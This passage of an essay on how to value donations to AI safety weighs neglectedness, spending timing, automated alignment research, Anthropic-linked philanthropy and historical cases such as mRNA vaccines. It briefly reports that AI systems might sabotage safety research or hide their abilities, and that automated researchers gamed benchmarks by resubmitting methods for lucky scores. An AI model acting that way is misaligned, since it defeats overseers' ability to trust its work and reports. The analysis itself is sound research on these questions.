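Other readers asked who would decide what the AI researchers work on. One expected the leaders of AI companies to decide, so a programme they did not respect would get no AI labour. Another replied that outside researchers can already use nearly the best models for their own projects, because companies compete to sell them. But companies might stop selling their strongest systems, or keep most of their computing power for their own research. Little AI labour would then be available to build on human work on an unpopular theory.

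The multiplicative model also leaves open which human work improves oversight. In a reply to the post on the two models, a reader compared two ways to get AI to solve a given problem. A researcher can study the problem now to become a better supervisor of the AI, or work on methods that let people use stronger AI systems without greater danger, such as monitoring the systems' reasoning. The reader expected the second to help more, partly because it would benefit every research problem. The post's author objected that nobody can measure the danger well enough to know it hasn't increased. The reader answered that it would be enough if a company's safety team were equally worried about using the weaker and the stronger systems.

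The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives reasons to expect a large amount of useful AI labour. He argues that building an AI system that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence without help, they could also build one of these systems and use it to do the remaining work much faster. He also argues that human supervision need not slow the research down, because AI systems could carry on while people check the results and step in when they find a problem. If he is right, the total depends less on human effort, and the additive model is more accurate.

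### Which research AI will speed up first

Carlsmith's argument depends on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how hard they are to check. Improvements on a clear numerical measure are the easiest. Experiments and mathematics are harder, but scientists have long experience of judging them. Conceptual research, where people can do little except think about the argument, is the hardest. He hopes AI systems will first do a great deal of experimental alignment research, and that this will produce better ways to check conceptual work.

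This could still take too long. Research that makes AI more capable often has a clear numerical measure of success, so AI may speed up that research before safety research. Carlsmith also worries that developers will not set aside enough time, computing power or staff, and that AI systems seeking power might sabotage the research or hide how well they can do it.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* tries to predict whether AI will speed up safety research or capabilities research first. The author scored five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including how easy it is to check results and how much the work depends on new ideas. The scores combine the author's judgement with ratings from AI models. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21, so the author expects most capabilities areas to become ten times as fast first. Alignment theory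 had the lowest score, 4.04, while tests for dangerous capabilities, at 5.93, scored higher than one capabilities area.

The author spent about a week on the forecast and warns that it is sensitive to how each factor is weighted. Capabilities research benefits most from having results that are easier to check. Its greater dependence on computing power, which extra AI researchers cannot supply, is an almost equally large disadvantage. Doubling the weight on computing power shrinks the gap to 6.0 against 5.9.

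One reader also objected that capabilities research will take longer to test as AI improves. Finding out whether a system is good at week-long tasks can take weeks, whereas many alignment experiments would still take minutes or hours.

The order determines how much AI labour goes into safety research before the deadline. Suppose people will contribute 1,000 researcher-years, and AI will contribute 9,000 a year once it can do safety research.

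| Time between useful AI safety research and the deadline | AI labour, in researcher-years | Value left in an extra human year (additive model) |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 9,000 | 10% |
| One month | 750 | 57% |
| None | 0 | 100% |

In one of the author's scenarios, capabilities research becomes ten times as fast in 2030, but alignment research doesn't speed up that much until 2032. AI would advance as much in those two years as in twenty at today's pace. People would have to do most of the work of solving any safety problem that became dangerous during that time.

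### What automated researchers could do in 2026

Recent evidence fits Carlsmith's view that AI does best where results are easy to check. In mathematics, software can verify a proof that is too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of machine-checkable code to 76,000.

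Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI on ten alignment problems that researchers can already measure, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. For each problem, five automated researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on small models, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The automated researchers knew their scores on several benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and did not know that a further benchmark existed.

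On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

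An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of training the models, compared with $150 an hour for a person. A count in dollars would therefore badly understate AI labour on problems like these, since $150 would buy one hour of human work or more than 37 hours of automated work.

The study is also relevant to the multiplicative model. The automated researchers did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction, so this kind of human guidance added little. But the systems still relied on human work, in the benchmarks and the published research they read. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on flattery, the systems achieved 20.7 percent of the possible improvement instead of 29.4 percent. This is weak evidence because they ran each version only once, but it suggests that earlier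 human research can make AI labour more productive even if human supervision does not.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65 percent on an automated test of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise scores on this type of test, so the result may be weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

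Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most cases involved resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score, and none affected the reported results. A system that tried harder to hide its cheating might escape their checks. Their approach also can't work on alignment failures that nobody has discovered yet, because no benchmark exists for them.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research without a fixed measure of success. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting changes in data. They gave an AI agent six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

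The authors rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and started from ideas similar to the authors' own. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests and drew broad conclusions from the failures. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their model budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later criticised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

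These failures concern judgement about what to try and when to start again, so they favour the multiplicative model for open-ended research. But there were only two papers, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with a different model and found similar faults. Both models were from mid-2026, and newer ones may do better. For a deadline several years away, the rate of improvement matters more than these scores.

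Greater ability may also make bad research harder to recognise. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that AI could produce convincing alignment research with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. This could happen without any system trying to deceive anyone, because many important alignment questions have no clear test. If only a tenth of the 9,000 researcher-years from AI were sound, an extra human year would keep 53 percent of its value instead of 10 percent. The unsound research could also do harm by convincing developers that a dangerous system is safe.

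## If spending now changes how much is spent later

The calculations so far assume that spending now doesn't change what others spend, so an extra dollar today adds exactly one dollar to what a field spends by its deadline. But early work may attract money and people that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. It may also lead other funders to hold back because someone else is already paying.

Let m be the number of dollars by which one extra dollar today raises X, the total at the deadline. Then:

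extra chance of success per dollar = m / (X ln(y/z))

The donor should therefore divide by X/m instead of X. Suppose the field in the opening example will spend $13 billion by its deadline. If each early dollar attracts one more, the denominator is $6.5 billion. If other funders withdraw 50 cents for each extra dollar, it is $26 billion. If they withdraw the whole dollar, the donation does nothing for the field, and its only benefit comes from what they do with the money they save.

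### Growth driven by past work

The model that favoured work on the sooner AI problem assumed that later funding does not respond to work done now, which Cotton-Barratt called "particularly questionable" in 2015. He therefore built another model at the opposite extreme, in which past work drives all of a field's growth. In this model, cumulative effort grows exponentially until people need the solution, and raising it by 1 percent today also raises it by 1 percent at every later date.

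With logarithmic returns, a 1 percent increase adds the same amount to the chance of success however large the total is. The deadline therefore doesn't affect the calculation, and the right denominator is z, the effort to date. The table applies both assumptions to the two-deadline field from earlier, which has spent $100 million, grows at 30 percent a year and works on a problem that could cost up to $100 billion.

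| Effect of an extra $1 million today | Deadline in 3 years | Deadline in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points added, unresponsive funding | 0.059 | 0.00036 |
| Percentage points added, growth driven by past work | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Rise in total effort by the deadline, growth driven by past work | $2.5 million | $403 million |

With the late deadline, the two assumptions give answers that differ by a factor of 400. The larger answer is right only if a $1 million donation brings in another $402 million from other people, which is about four times the growth Ord hoped for from early movement building.

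The date of a donation also matters more. By year four the field's total is $332 million, so $1 million is a smaller proportional increase and adds only 0.044 percentage points. Waiting four years cuts the donation's value to less than a third, even if the deadline is twenty years away.

Growth driven by past work also changes the result for problems without a deadline. In the earlier comparison of two $30 million fields, an extra $1 million brought the solution forward by 12 days if it was about to be found, but by less if spending grew first. If the donation raises all later effort in proportion, the speed-up stays at 12 days whenever the solution comes. Dividing by this year's budget is then exactly right for both fields.

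To compare the sooner AI problem, S, with the later one, L, Cotton-Barratt needed only the probability of each and h, the work people had already done on it:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Five researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the ratio of past work on the later problem to past work on the sooner one at 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10. Multiplying the median of 3 by the probability ratio of 0.22 gives 0.66, so extra work on the later problem was about one and a half times as valuable. Extra work on the sooner problem is more valuable if the later one has already received more than about 4.5 times as much work, as two of the five thought. Multiplying the lowest estimates of the two ratios gives 0.17, and multiplying the highest gives 17.

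Cotton-Barratt thought the assumption that both fields would keep growing exponentially was probably unrealistic, and noted that it favours the later problem. He also assumed that work on one problem does not help the other field grow, and could not tell which problem this favours. He expected the truth to lie between this model and the one in which spending now does not affect later funding, which gave 3.3. Halfway between the two results on a logarithmic scale is about 1.5, a small advantage for the sooner problem compared with how much the estimates vary.

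### When part of the growth responds

To see what lies between the extremes, suppose that a fraction k of a field's growth responds to past work. The rest comes from outside events, such as news about more capable AI systems. This is an illustration and does not come from Cotton-Barratt. If the field grows at rate g, the extra effort from a donation grows at rate kg. By the deadline, one extra dollar has become (X/z)^k dollars, so:

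denominator = X/m = z^k × X^(1−k)

The table applies this to the two-deadline field, again with a 20 percent chance that the deadline is in three years and an 80 percent chance that it is in twenty years.

| Share of growth that responds | Denominator for the late deadline | Average percentage points added by $1 million | Share of that from the late deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40 billion | 0.012 | 2% |
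| 25% | $9 billion | 0.016 | 8% |
| 50% | $2 billion | 0.024 | 24% |
| 75% | $450 million | 0.049 | 53% |
| All | $100 million | 0.145 | 80% |

If half of the growth responds, the donation is worth twice as much as if none of it responds, but only a sixth as much as if all of it responds. A donor who thinks early work causes some of the growth should therefore not go back to dividing by past spending. The case for preparing mainly for the early deadline also weakens as k rises, and disappears when k reaches about three-quarters.

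The fraction probably depends on the kind of work. Recruiting people is likely to raise later effort more than writing a technical report that few people read, so two projects in the same field can need different denominators.

### The best schedule for a single funder

*The optimal timing of spending on AI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all of a community's money for AI safety. Each year the funder decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI developers, which ranges from personal connections to new laws, and keeps the rest invested. The funder aims to maximise the chance that AGI goes well, whenever it arrives.

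With their best guesses for the inputs, and leaving out constants, research and influence change as follows:

yearly change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

yearly change in influence = (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × competition factor − 25% of existing influence

The exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 on spending represent diminishing returns within a year. Doubling research spending produces 23 percent more new research, and doubling influence spending produces 15 percent more new influence. The percentages at the end represent research becoming outdated and influence fading.

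The model accounts for other people's spending mainly through a competition factor, which falls as more groups try to influence AI developers and more companies build AI, because each dollar then buys less influence. Cook and Corlouer set the factor at 1 for 2015 and 0.6 for 2022, and assumed it would eventually fall to 0.02, making influence fifty times as expensive as in 2015. The factor follows a fixed path, so the funder's actions do not change it.

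In this model, how much new research an extra dollar produces depends mainly on how much else is spent that year. If yearly research spending is ten times as high, an extra dollar produces about a fifth as much new research, however much the funder has spent in the past. This supports counting annual spending, although the value of the new research still depends on how much research exists when AGI arrives.

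The stocks of research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. As a result, extra money does not follow the 1/X rule. Cook and Corlouer varied the starting budget around their estimate of $4 billion:

| Starting budget | Chance of success, discounted for later dates |
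|---|---|
| $40 million | 4% |
| $400 million | 9% |
| $4 billion | 32% |
| $40 billion | 67% |

Under logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase would add the same amount. Here the increases add 5, 23 and 35 percentage points. The average extra dollar between $400 million and $4 billion is worth about half as much as one between $40 million and $400 million, instead of a tenth. These figures depend on their assumption about the shape of the curve, for which they had no direct evidence, but they show how much a different view of difficulty can reduce the effect of crowding.

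They found that the best schedule for 2022 to 2030 depended heavily on the median date for AGI and how hard it would be to make AGI safe. The table gives the approximate share of its capital that the funder should spend each year.

| Difficulty of success | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5 to 6.5% |

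Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3 percent a year, and concluded that it should spend faster. In their model, the best schedule raised the chance of success by 2 to 39 percent compared with spending a constant 4 percent a year. These are relative gains, so a chance of 20 percent would rise to at most about 28 percent.

Slower growth in the community's wealth lowers the best spending rate, while weaker diminishing returns raise it. A richer funder should spend a larger share of its capital. A funder with little money may do better to save until it can reach the steep part of the curve. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty in nearly all the inputs at once, the best constant rate fell to between 4 and 6 percent. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8 percent a year before then and 6 percent afterwards. He based these results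 on few samples.

The inputs date from 2022. Metaculus's median forecast for AGI was then 2040, but by 2026 it had moved to 2032. More than half of the $32 billion that Cook counted as the wider community's wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks. Cook also says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each input, and only five on some.

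In this model, unlike Cotton-Barratt's, growth is proportional to the money the funder has not spent. The initial rate is 20 percent a year, roughly the rate at which the community's wealth grew between 2015 and 2022. But part of that historical growth came from new donors, some of whom may have joined because of work the community had already paid for. If so, spending also produces growth, and the model understates the case for spending early. Cook and Corlouer tried adding new funders on a fixed schedule and doubted it would change their advice much, but that test doesn't cover funders who join because of earlier work.

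They thought the model's biggest weakness was its treatment of research by outsiders. The funder can ignore outsiders if they do little research, but its own schedule hardly matters if they do a great deal. The weakness is most serious for late dates, when a growing field may have many other sources of money.

### Several funders with different plans

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, objected in a comment that the method works only for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget and whose choices do not affect anyone else's. A funder with part of the budget is in a game with the others, since each one's best plan depends on what the rest will do. Such games quickly become too hard to solve as they get more detailed. Trammell thought that the general approach was largely right for a single funder, but that the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable.

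Cook called the point about other funders fair. The project began with a narrower problem, the risk that AI causes suffering on a vast scale, which had essentially one large funder. He still thought the assumption worked well enough for AI risk in general, because the funders share a goal. He also guessed that their work did not much change how AI companies divide their effort between safety and capabilities.

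One of the mistakes concerned money saved for the last months before AGI, when funders know it is close. The calculated value of spending that money depended on whether amounts were in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results left out such last-minute spending, but later wrote that he had not rerun the model with a correction.

Funders who share a goal may still want to spend at different times. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, analyses two funders who support the same cause but differ in patience, meaning how much weight they give to later benefits. In the simplest case, the impatient funder pays for everything early on and the patient one pays for everything later. The impatient funder also gains from moving first, because it can spend faster knowing that the patient funder will cover the later years. Funders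 seem to differ in patience in practice. In a survey of donors in the effective altruism community, 44 percent of 377 respondents gave later benefits the same weight as earlier ones, while 10 percent discounted them by at least 5 percent a year.

Trammell assumes that each funder's total budget is fixed, so holding back changes when the money is spent but not how much there is. Even so, the delay can remove most of a donation's value when the deadline is uncertain. Suppose an extra $1 million reaches the two-deadline field this year, and a patient funder responds by postponing $1 million of its own spending until year five. Total effort is still $1 million higher if the deadline comes in twenty years, but if it comes in three, the total is no higher than it would have been without the donation. When other funders didn't respond, the early deadline accounted for 98 percent of the donation's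 value, so the postponement removes almost all of the benefit.

### New money from AI companies

The choice of denominator became a practical question for donors in 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money, all of which depend on the share price. The company gave 5 percent of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, to a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. Employees have pledged shares that Anthropic will match, up to three for one. Together, the fund, the pledges and the matches were worth about $144 billion that day. The seven founders also intend to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, but are not legally bound to do so.

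Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. If a tenth of the $144 billion did, it would exceed what the field in the opening example would spend in twenty years. Even a small share would matter to individual organisations. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A thousandth of the $144 billion would pay for four such grants.

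The foundation that controls OpenAI could add to the total. It holds a 26 percent stake in the company, worth about $130 billion in late 2025, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*.

Spending by safety donors this year hardly affects Anthropic's share price, so it has little effect on the size of these sums. It may have more effect on the fraction that goes to AI safety, because many of the company's founders and staff have ties to effective altruism. Money spent now on organisations that could make good use of a large grant might influence where the new donors give.

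Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. As in the earlier example of a budget that jumps, the timing matters a lot to anyone deciding whether to give first. Money in donor-advised funds, accounts from which people recommend grants, could arrive even later because the law sets no minimum yearly payout.

Kaufman (2025), a donor, had planned for this a year earlier in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could split it evenly between the two years or give it all now. Giving the second $100,000 this year would raise this year's funding by 9 percent, while giving it next year would raise that year's by only 1 percent. Kaufman therefore considered drawing on his savings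 to give more before the new money arrived. He regretted not having given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

His example divides by annual spending. If only the two-year total mattered, the $100,000 would do equal good in either year, because the charity would receive $11.2 million in total either way. Giving early is better if returns diminish within each year, for instance because an organisation cannot hire ten times as many good people at once. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, the $100,000 would produce about 4.6 times as much research this year as next. Kaufman also argued that early money can help an organisation prepare to use later funding well.

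He warned that Anthropic might fail, that its staff might prefer other causes, and that the share sale might take a long time. A prediction market he cited had a median date of June 2027 for the sale, but it happened seven months sooner.

Large funders have also started to move spending forward. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which funds global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the organization might grow a lot because it wanted to "spend faster in response to these trends", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. When funders do this, expected future money raises this year's budget, which narrows the gap between a count of present spending and a count of future spending. It also makes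 small donors who rush to give first less useful than Kaufman's example suggests, because the large funders are rushing too.

More money will not immediately produce more work. Kumar Garg, whose organisation matches funders with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that spending philanthropic capital is hard. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months looking for obstacles to growing quickly. Recipients need mobile phones, so it raised money to supply many more phones. Work that depends on such preparations will grow more slowly than the announced funding, so a donor who counts pledges as future work may judge a problem to be less neglected than it is.

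The new money may also be spread unevenly within AI safety. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that it is unlikely to reach groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, because donors from the industry may avoid its critics. Anthropic has also ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. Future spending on such work could therefore stay small while the rest of the field becomes crowded. But if other donors notice this and move their money to the groups that Anthropic's staff avoid, those groups will also become less neglected.

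## What early work achieved in fields that later grew

When a field's budget jumps, the early spending can become a tiny share of the total. Dividing by that total assumes that people who join later could have done the early work in time and at about the same cost. The mRNA vaccines against covid-19 are a useful test of this assumption, because the US government spent over ninety times as much on them in the first 27 months of the pandemic as in the 35 years before it.

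### Vaccine funding before and after 2020

An mRNA vaccine gives the body's cells temporary instructions for making part of a virus, so the immune system learns to recognise it. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, traced the public money behind these vaccines back to 1985. They used patents and published histories to identify 205 researchers who might have contributed to the key inventions. They linked those researchers' papers to 2,676 grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and judged 34 of the grants directly related to the vaccines. They then added spending by the Department of Defense and by BARDA, a federal agency that funds the development of vaccines and drugs against health emergencies.

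The total up to March 2022 was $31.9 billion in 2022 prices. The government had spent $337 million of this before 2020, but the early share depends on what the total includes:

| Spending included | Before 2020 | January 2020 to March 2022 | Early share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH basic and translational science | $89 million | $50 million | 64% |
| All research and development | $337 million | $2.4 billion | 12% |
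| Research, development and vaccine purchases | $337 million | $31.6 billion | 1% |

Most of the money bought doses. Advance orders encouraged companies to move quickly but could not supply a missing scientific result. The 12 percent is therefore a better guide than the 1 percent to how much of the research came early.

That figure is still rough. Almost half of the early money was a single BARDA award to Moderna in 2016 for a Zika vaccine, which means much of the "early" spending came only a few years before the pandemic. But Lalani and colleagues also left out $5.9 billion in NIH grants they considered only indirectly related. If most of that money came before 2020, including it would raise the early share of research and development spending to around 70 percent. They also left out spending by private companies, foundations and other governments, although Canada paid for much of the work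 on one key invention and Germany supported the founders of BioNTech.

### Why a small share could decide the date

The vaccines used at least four earlier advances:

- **A way to deliver mRNA.** Lipid nanoparticles, tiny particles of fat that protect mRNA and carry it into cells, grew out of research on similar particles in the 1960s.
- **mRNA that the body tolerates.** In 2005, after more than a decade of work, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman made mRNA that did not cause severe inflammation. By 2008 they had also made it more stable.
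- **The right target.** The spike protein on a coronavirus changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell. Research on another virus, RSV, showed in 2013 that the shape before fusion makes a better target. Researchers found the corresponding shape in a human coronavirus in 2016, and in the new virus within weeks of the pandemic's start. The 2020 vaccines make cells produce a spike held in that shape.
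- **Experience with mRNA vaccines in people.** The first human trial, of a rabies vaccine, began in 2013 after the Department of Defense had funded its developer, CureVac.

Without this $337 million of work, the vaccines would have come about four months later, assuming that pandemic spending could have bought the missing results at their original cost. The government spent an average of $88 million a month on research and development during the pandemic. The 1/R(n) speed-up gives this estimate.

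The delay would have been longer if researchers had had to complete the steps in order. They began studying the structure of RSV in 2009, found the important shape in 2013 and took three more years to find it in a human coronavirus. Even at twice that speed, repeating these steps would have taken three and a half years. Extra money in 2020 could have paid for more laboratories and larger trials but might not have shortened this sequence much. A small early budget could therefore have determined the date, even though most of the spending came later.

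We can only guess how much the early mRNA research achieved, because nobody observed a 2020 without it. A world without mRNA vaccines might still have had other covid-19 vaccines fairly soon. *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, an INSEAD Knowledge article, reports that more than 150 teams were looking for one in 2020. All covid-19 vaccines together prevented an estimated 20 million deaths in their first year, but that figure doesn't show how many people would have died if the mRNA vaccines alone had been late.

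Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that did not develop an mRNA vaccine quickly. He concluded that years of technical research and clinical experience, along with government support, had helped the two successful companies. This fits the view that later money depends on earlier work, but a comparison of three companies cannot separate the effect of experience from the effects of other differences between them.

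Another limitation is that Lalani and colleagues started with a successful product and looked for the work behind it, so their method could not find early research that led nowhere. They note that HIV vaccine research, which cost an estimated $15 billion, suffered repeated setbacks but helped prepare the way for the covid-19 vaccines. A donor choosing among vaccine technologies in 1995 would not have known which research to spend $337 million on. An estimate of the return on early research in general must include the failures, so this study can't provide one.

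Some of the early money may also have attracted more. The Department of Defense began investing in vaccines based on genetic material in 2011, which Lalani and colleagues regard as a strong signal that the government believed in the technology. They did not measure how much other funding followed.

### How often someone else finds the same thing

Studies of simultaneous discovery test more broadly whether others would have done the work anyway. There are many famous examples, such as Newton and Leibniz independently developing calculus, but a list of them cannot show how often discoveries are duplicated.

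Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the rewards for being first in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Before publishing, they must upload their results to a shared database, which normally keeps them secret for two to six months. Hill and Stein looked for cases where two or more teams had uploaded a structure of the same or a very similar protein before any of them could see another's result.

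They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 percent. The losing result became public between two weeks and about a year after the winner's. In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine beat a team at Leiden University by nine weeks with an almost identical structure. Without the Irvine team's work, the result would have become public nine weeks later.

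The 5 percent understates how many results someone else would eventually have reached, because it includes only rivals who had already finished. A team that needed three more years would usually learn of the published structure and change its plans, so nobody can observe when it would have succeeded. The study's design also makes the gaps short, so they are weak evidence of the typical delay if a discoverer had never worked on the problem.

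Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews evidence from other fields. The table combines some of it with Hill and Stein's result.

| Evidence | Sample | Sign of duplication |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of scientists in 1966 | 1,947 people | Another researcher had already beaten 1.2% to their current result |
| Protein structures, 1999 to 2017 | 67,297 projects | About 5% were in a late race |
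| Technical terms new to evolutionary medicine, 2007 to 2011 | 3,488 terms | 5.6% appeared first in more than one paper in the same year |
| US patents, applications from about 1996 to 2012 | 6.3 million patents | At most about 0.02% led to a formal dispute over who invented first |

The rows use different measures, so they aren't directly comparable. The 1966 study surveyed people partway through their work, and Clancy estimates that about 2.5 percent of their projects would have lost out by the end. The evolutionary medicine figure may include authors who used a new term in two of their own papers.

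*Idea twins* (Bikard 2020) uses citations to find simultaneous discoveries across science. If other researchers repeatedly cite two papers side by side for the same point, their authors probably share credit for the discovery. The method produced 10,927 pairs in a medical database of 29.3 million papers. It detects only papers with enough citations and readable text, so dividing the number of pairs by the number of papers does not give a reliable rate of simultaneous discovery.

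### From simultaneous discovery to a delay

Clancy estimates how long a result would be delayed if a researcher abandoned the project. He supposes that others have a constant 2 to 3 percent chance of completing it each year, which leaves a 54 to 67 percent chance that the result is still missing after twenty years. For an important idea that more people are pursuing, he considers a 10 percent yearly chance, which reduces the chance that it is still missing to 12 percent.

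A constant chance is less plausible in a growing field. The last column of the table therefore uses a chance that rises in proportion to annual effort, which grows by 26 percent a year as in the opening example. This assumption is illustrative and does not come from Clancy.

| Yearly chance at first | Median wait, constant effort | Still missing after 20 years, constant effort | Median wait, growing effort |
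|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 690 years | 98% | 22 years |
| 2.5% | 27 years | 60% | 9 years |
| 10% | 7 years | 12% | 4 years |

Later growth can replace much of the early work, but often only after years, which may be too late if the deadline is near. Suppose other researchers start with a 10 percent yearly chance of reaching a result without the original researcher. If effort grows, they are almost certain to reach it within twenty years but have only a 37 percent chance of doing so within three.

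The starting chance matters as much as the growth, and it varies with how important people expect a result to be. In structural biology, the most contested group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Projects in the races Hill and Stein studied averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other projects. Clancy concludes that ideas whose importance is obvious in advance probably have several potential discoverers, while an idea that looks important only in hindsight may have none.

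Researchers may also misjudge how replaceable they are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to estimate the chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication. Their average guess was 27 percent, but the chance estimated from the database is about 3 percent.

Long separations between scientific communities give some evidence on longer delays. During the First World War, scientists on opposing sides had little access to each other's journals. Clancy describes a study of paper titles which found that the two sides' topics moved further apart each year, instead of the two sides duplicating each other's work. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed some subjects far beyond what Americans had done. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for twenty years before he learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar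 ones.

But a field can miss a particular discovery for twenty years and not fall twenty years behind, because it may reach the same goal another way. When Soviet mathematicians and their ideas reached the United States, the number of American mathematics papers and their citations changed little. The most important ideas may have already arrived, or American mathematicians may have found other methods. Studies that look for identical results cannot measure how often a field reaches its goal without a particular discovery.

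### Counting AI safety researchers

None of these studies covers AI safety, where many questions are less well defined than the shape of a protein. The available counts show how quickly AI safety has grown, which is enough to compare the possible denominators.

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time, or the equivalent in part-time work. He estimates that about 600 did technical research, up from 300 in 2022, and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical questions, up from 100. He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety.

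The technical headcount doubled in three years, which implies growth of 26 percent a year. A curve fitted to the data from 2010 to 2025 gives 21 percent. The published list has only one headcount and a founding year for each organisation, so the curve probably misses some of the growth within older organisations. One reader thought the figures for 2025 showed growth slowing. McAleese replied that the year was not over, so his list left out organisations that had yet to start.

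The table shows what different growth rates imply for technical research. Its estimates of past work assume that the field has always grown at the rate shown, or at 21 percent in the case without further growth.

| Researcher-years of technical work | No growth after 2025 | 21% a year | 26% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2025 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| To date | 3,100 | 3,100 | 2,600 |
| Total by 2035 | 9,100 | 21,000 | 26,000 |
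| Total by 2045 | 15,000 | 142,000 | 264,000 |

Under the 1/X rule, assuming 21 percent growth, an extra researcher-year is worth about a seventh of its value at today's total if the deadline is 2035, and 1/45 if it is 2045. If the field stops growing, the fractions are about a third and a fifth.

This comparison depends more on the growth rate than on the exact headcount. Ben, a reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, said that the centre had about 18 people doing technical safety work, while the list had 10. He also pointed out that many Chinese groups and university researchers were missing. Another reader thought that only about a quarter of the 25 people listed at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence did relevant work. If the true numbers were twice as high in every year, every total in the table would double, but their ratios would stay the same.

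Spending is harder to count. *Field Building Analysis*, an online reference page that relies on an earlier overview, puts philanthropic funding for AI safety at $110 million to $130 million in 2024. This estimate excludes what AI companies and governments spend on their own safety staff. If philanthropic funding grew by 21 percent every year, past and future, donors would have given a total of about $630 million by 2024 and about $28 billion by 2044. The expected gifts of Anthropic shares could make the 2044 figure much too low.

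The counts also can't show whether early researchers caused the later growth. McAleese found that non-technical work began to grow faster around 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT brought AI to wide public attention. The British and American government institutes for AI safety and the European AI Office, all founded in 2023 or 2024, account for about 135 of the people on his lists. Governments might have created these bodies in response to new AI systems even if nobody had worked on AI safety before. Or they may have needed the ideas and staff that a small field had spent years producing.
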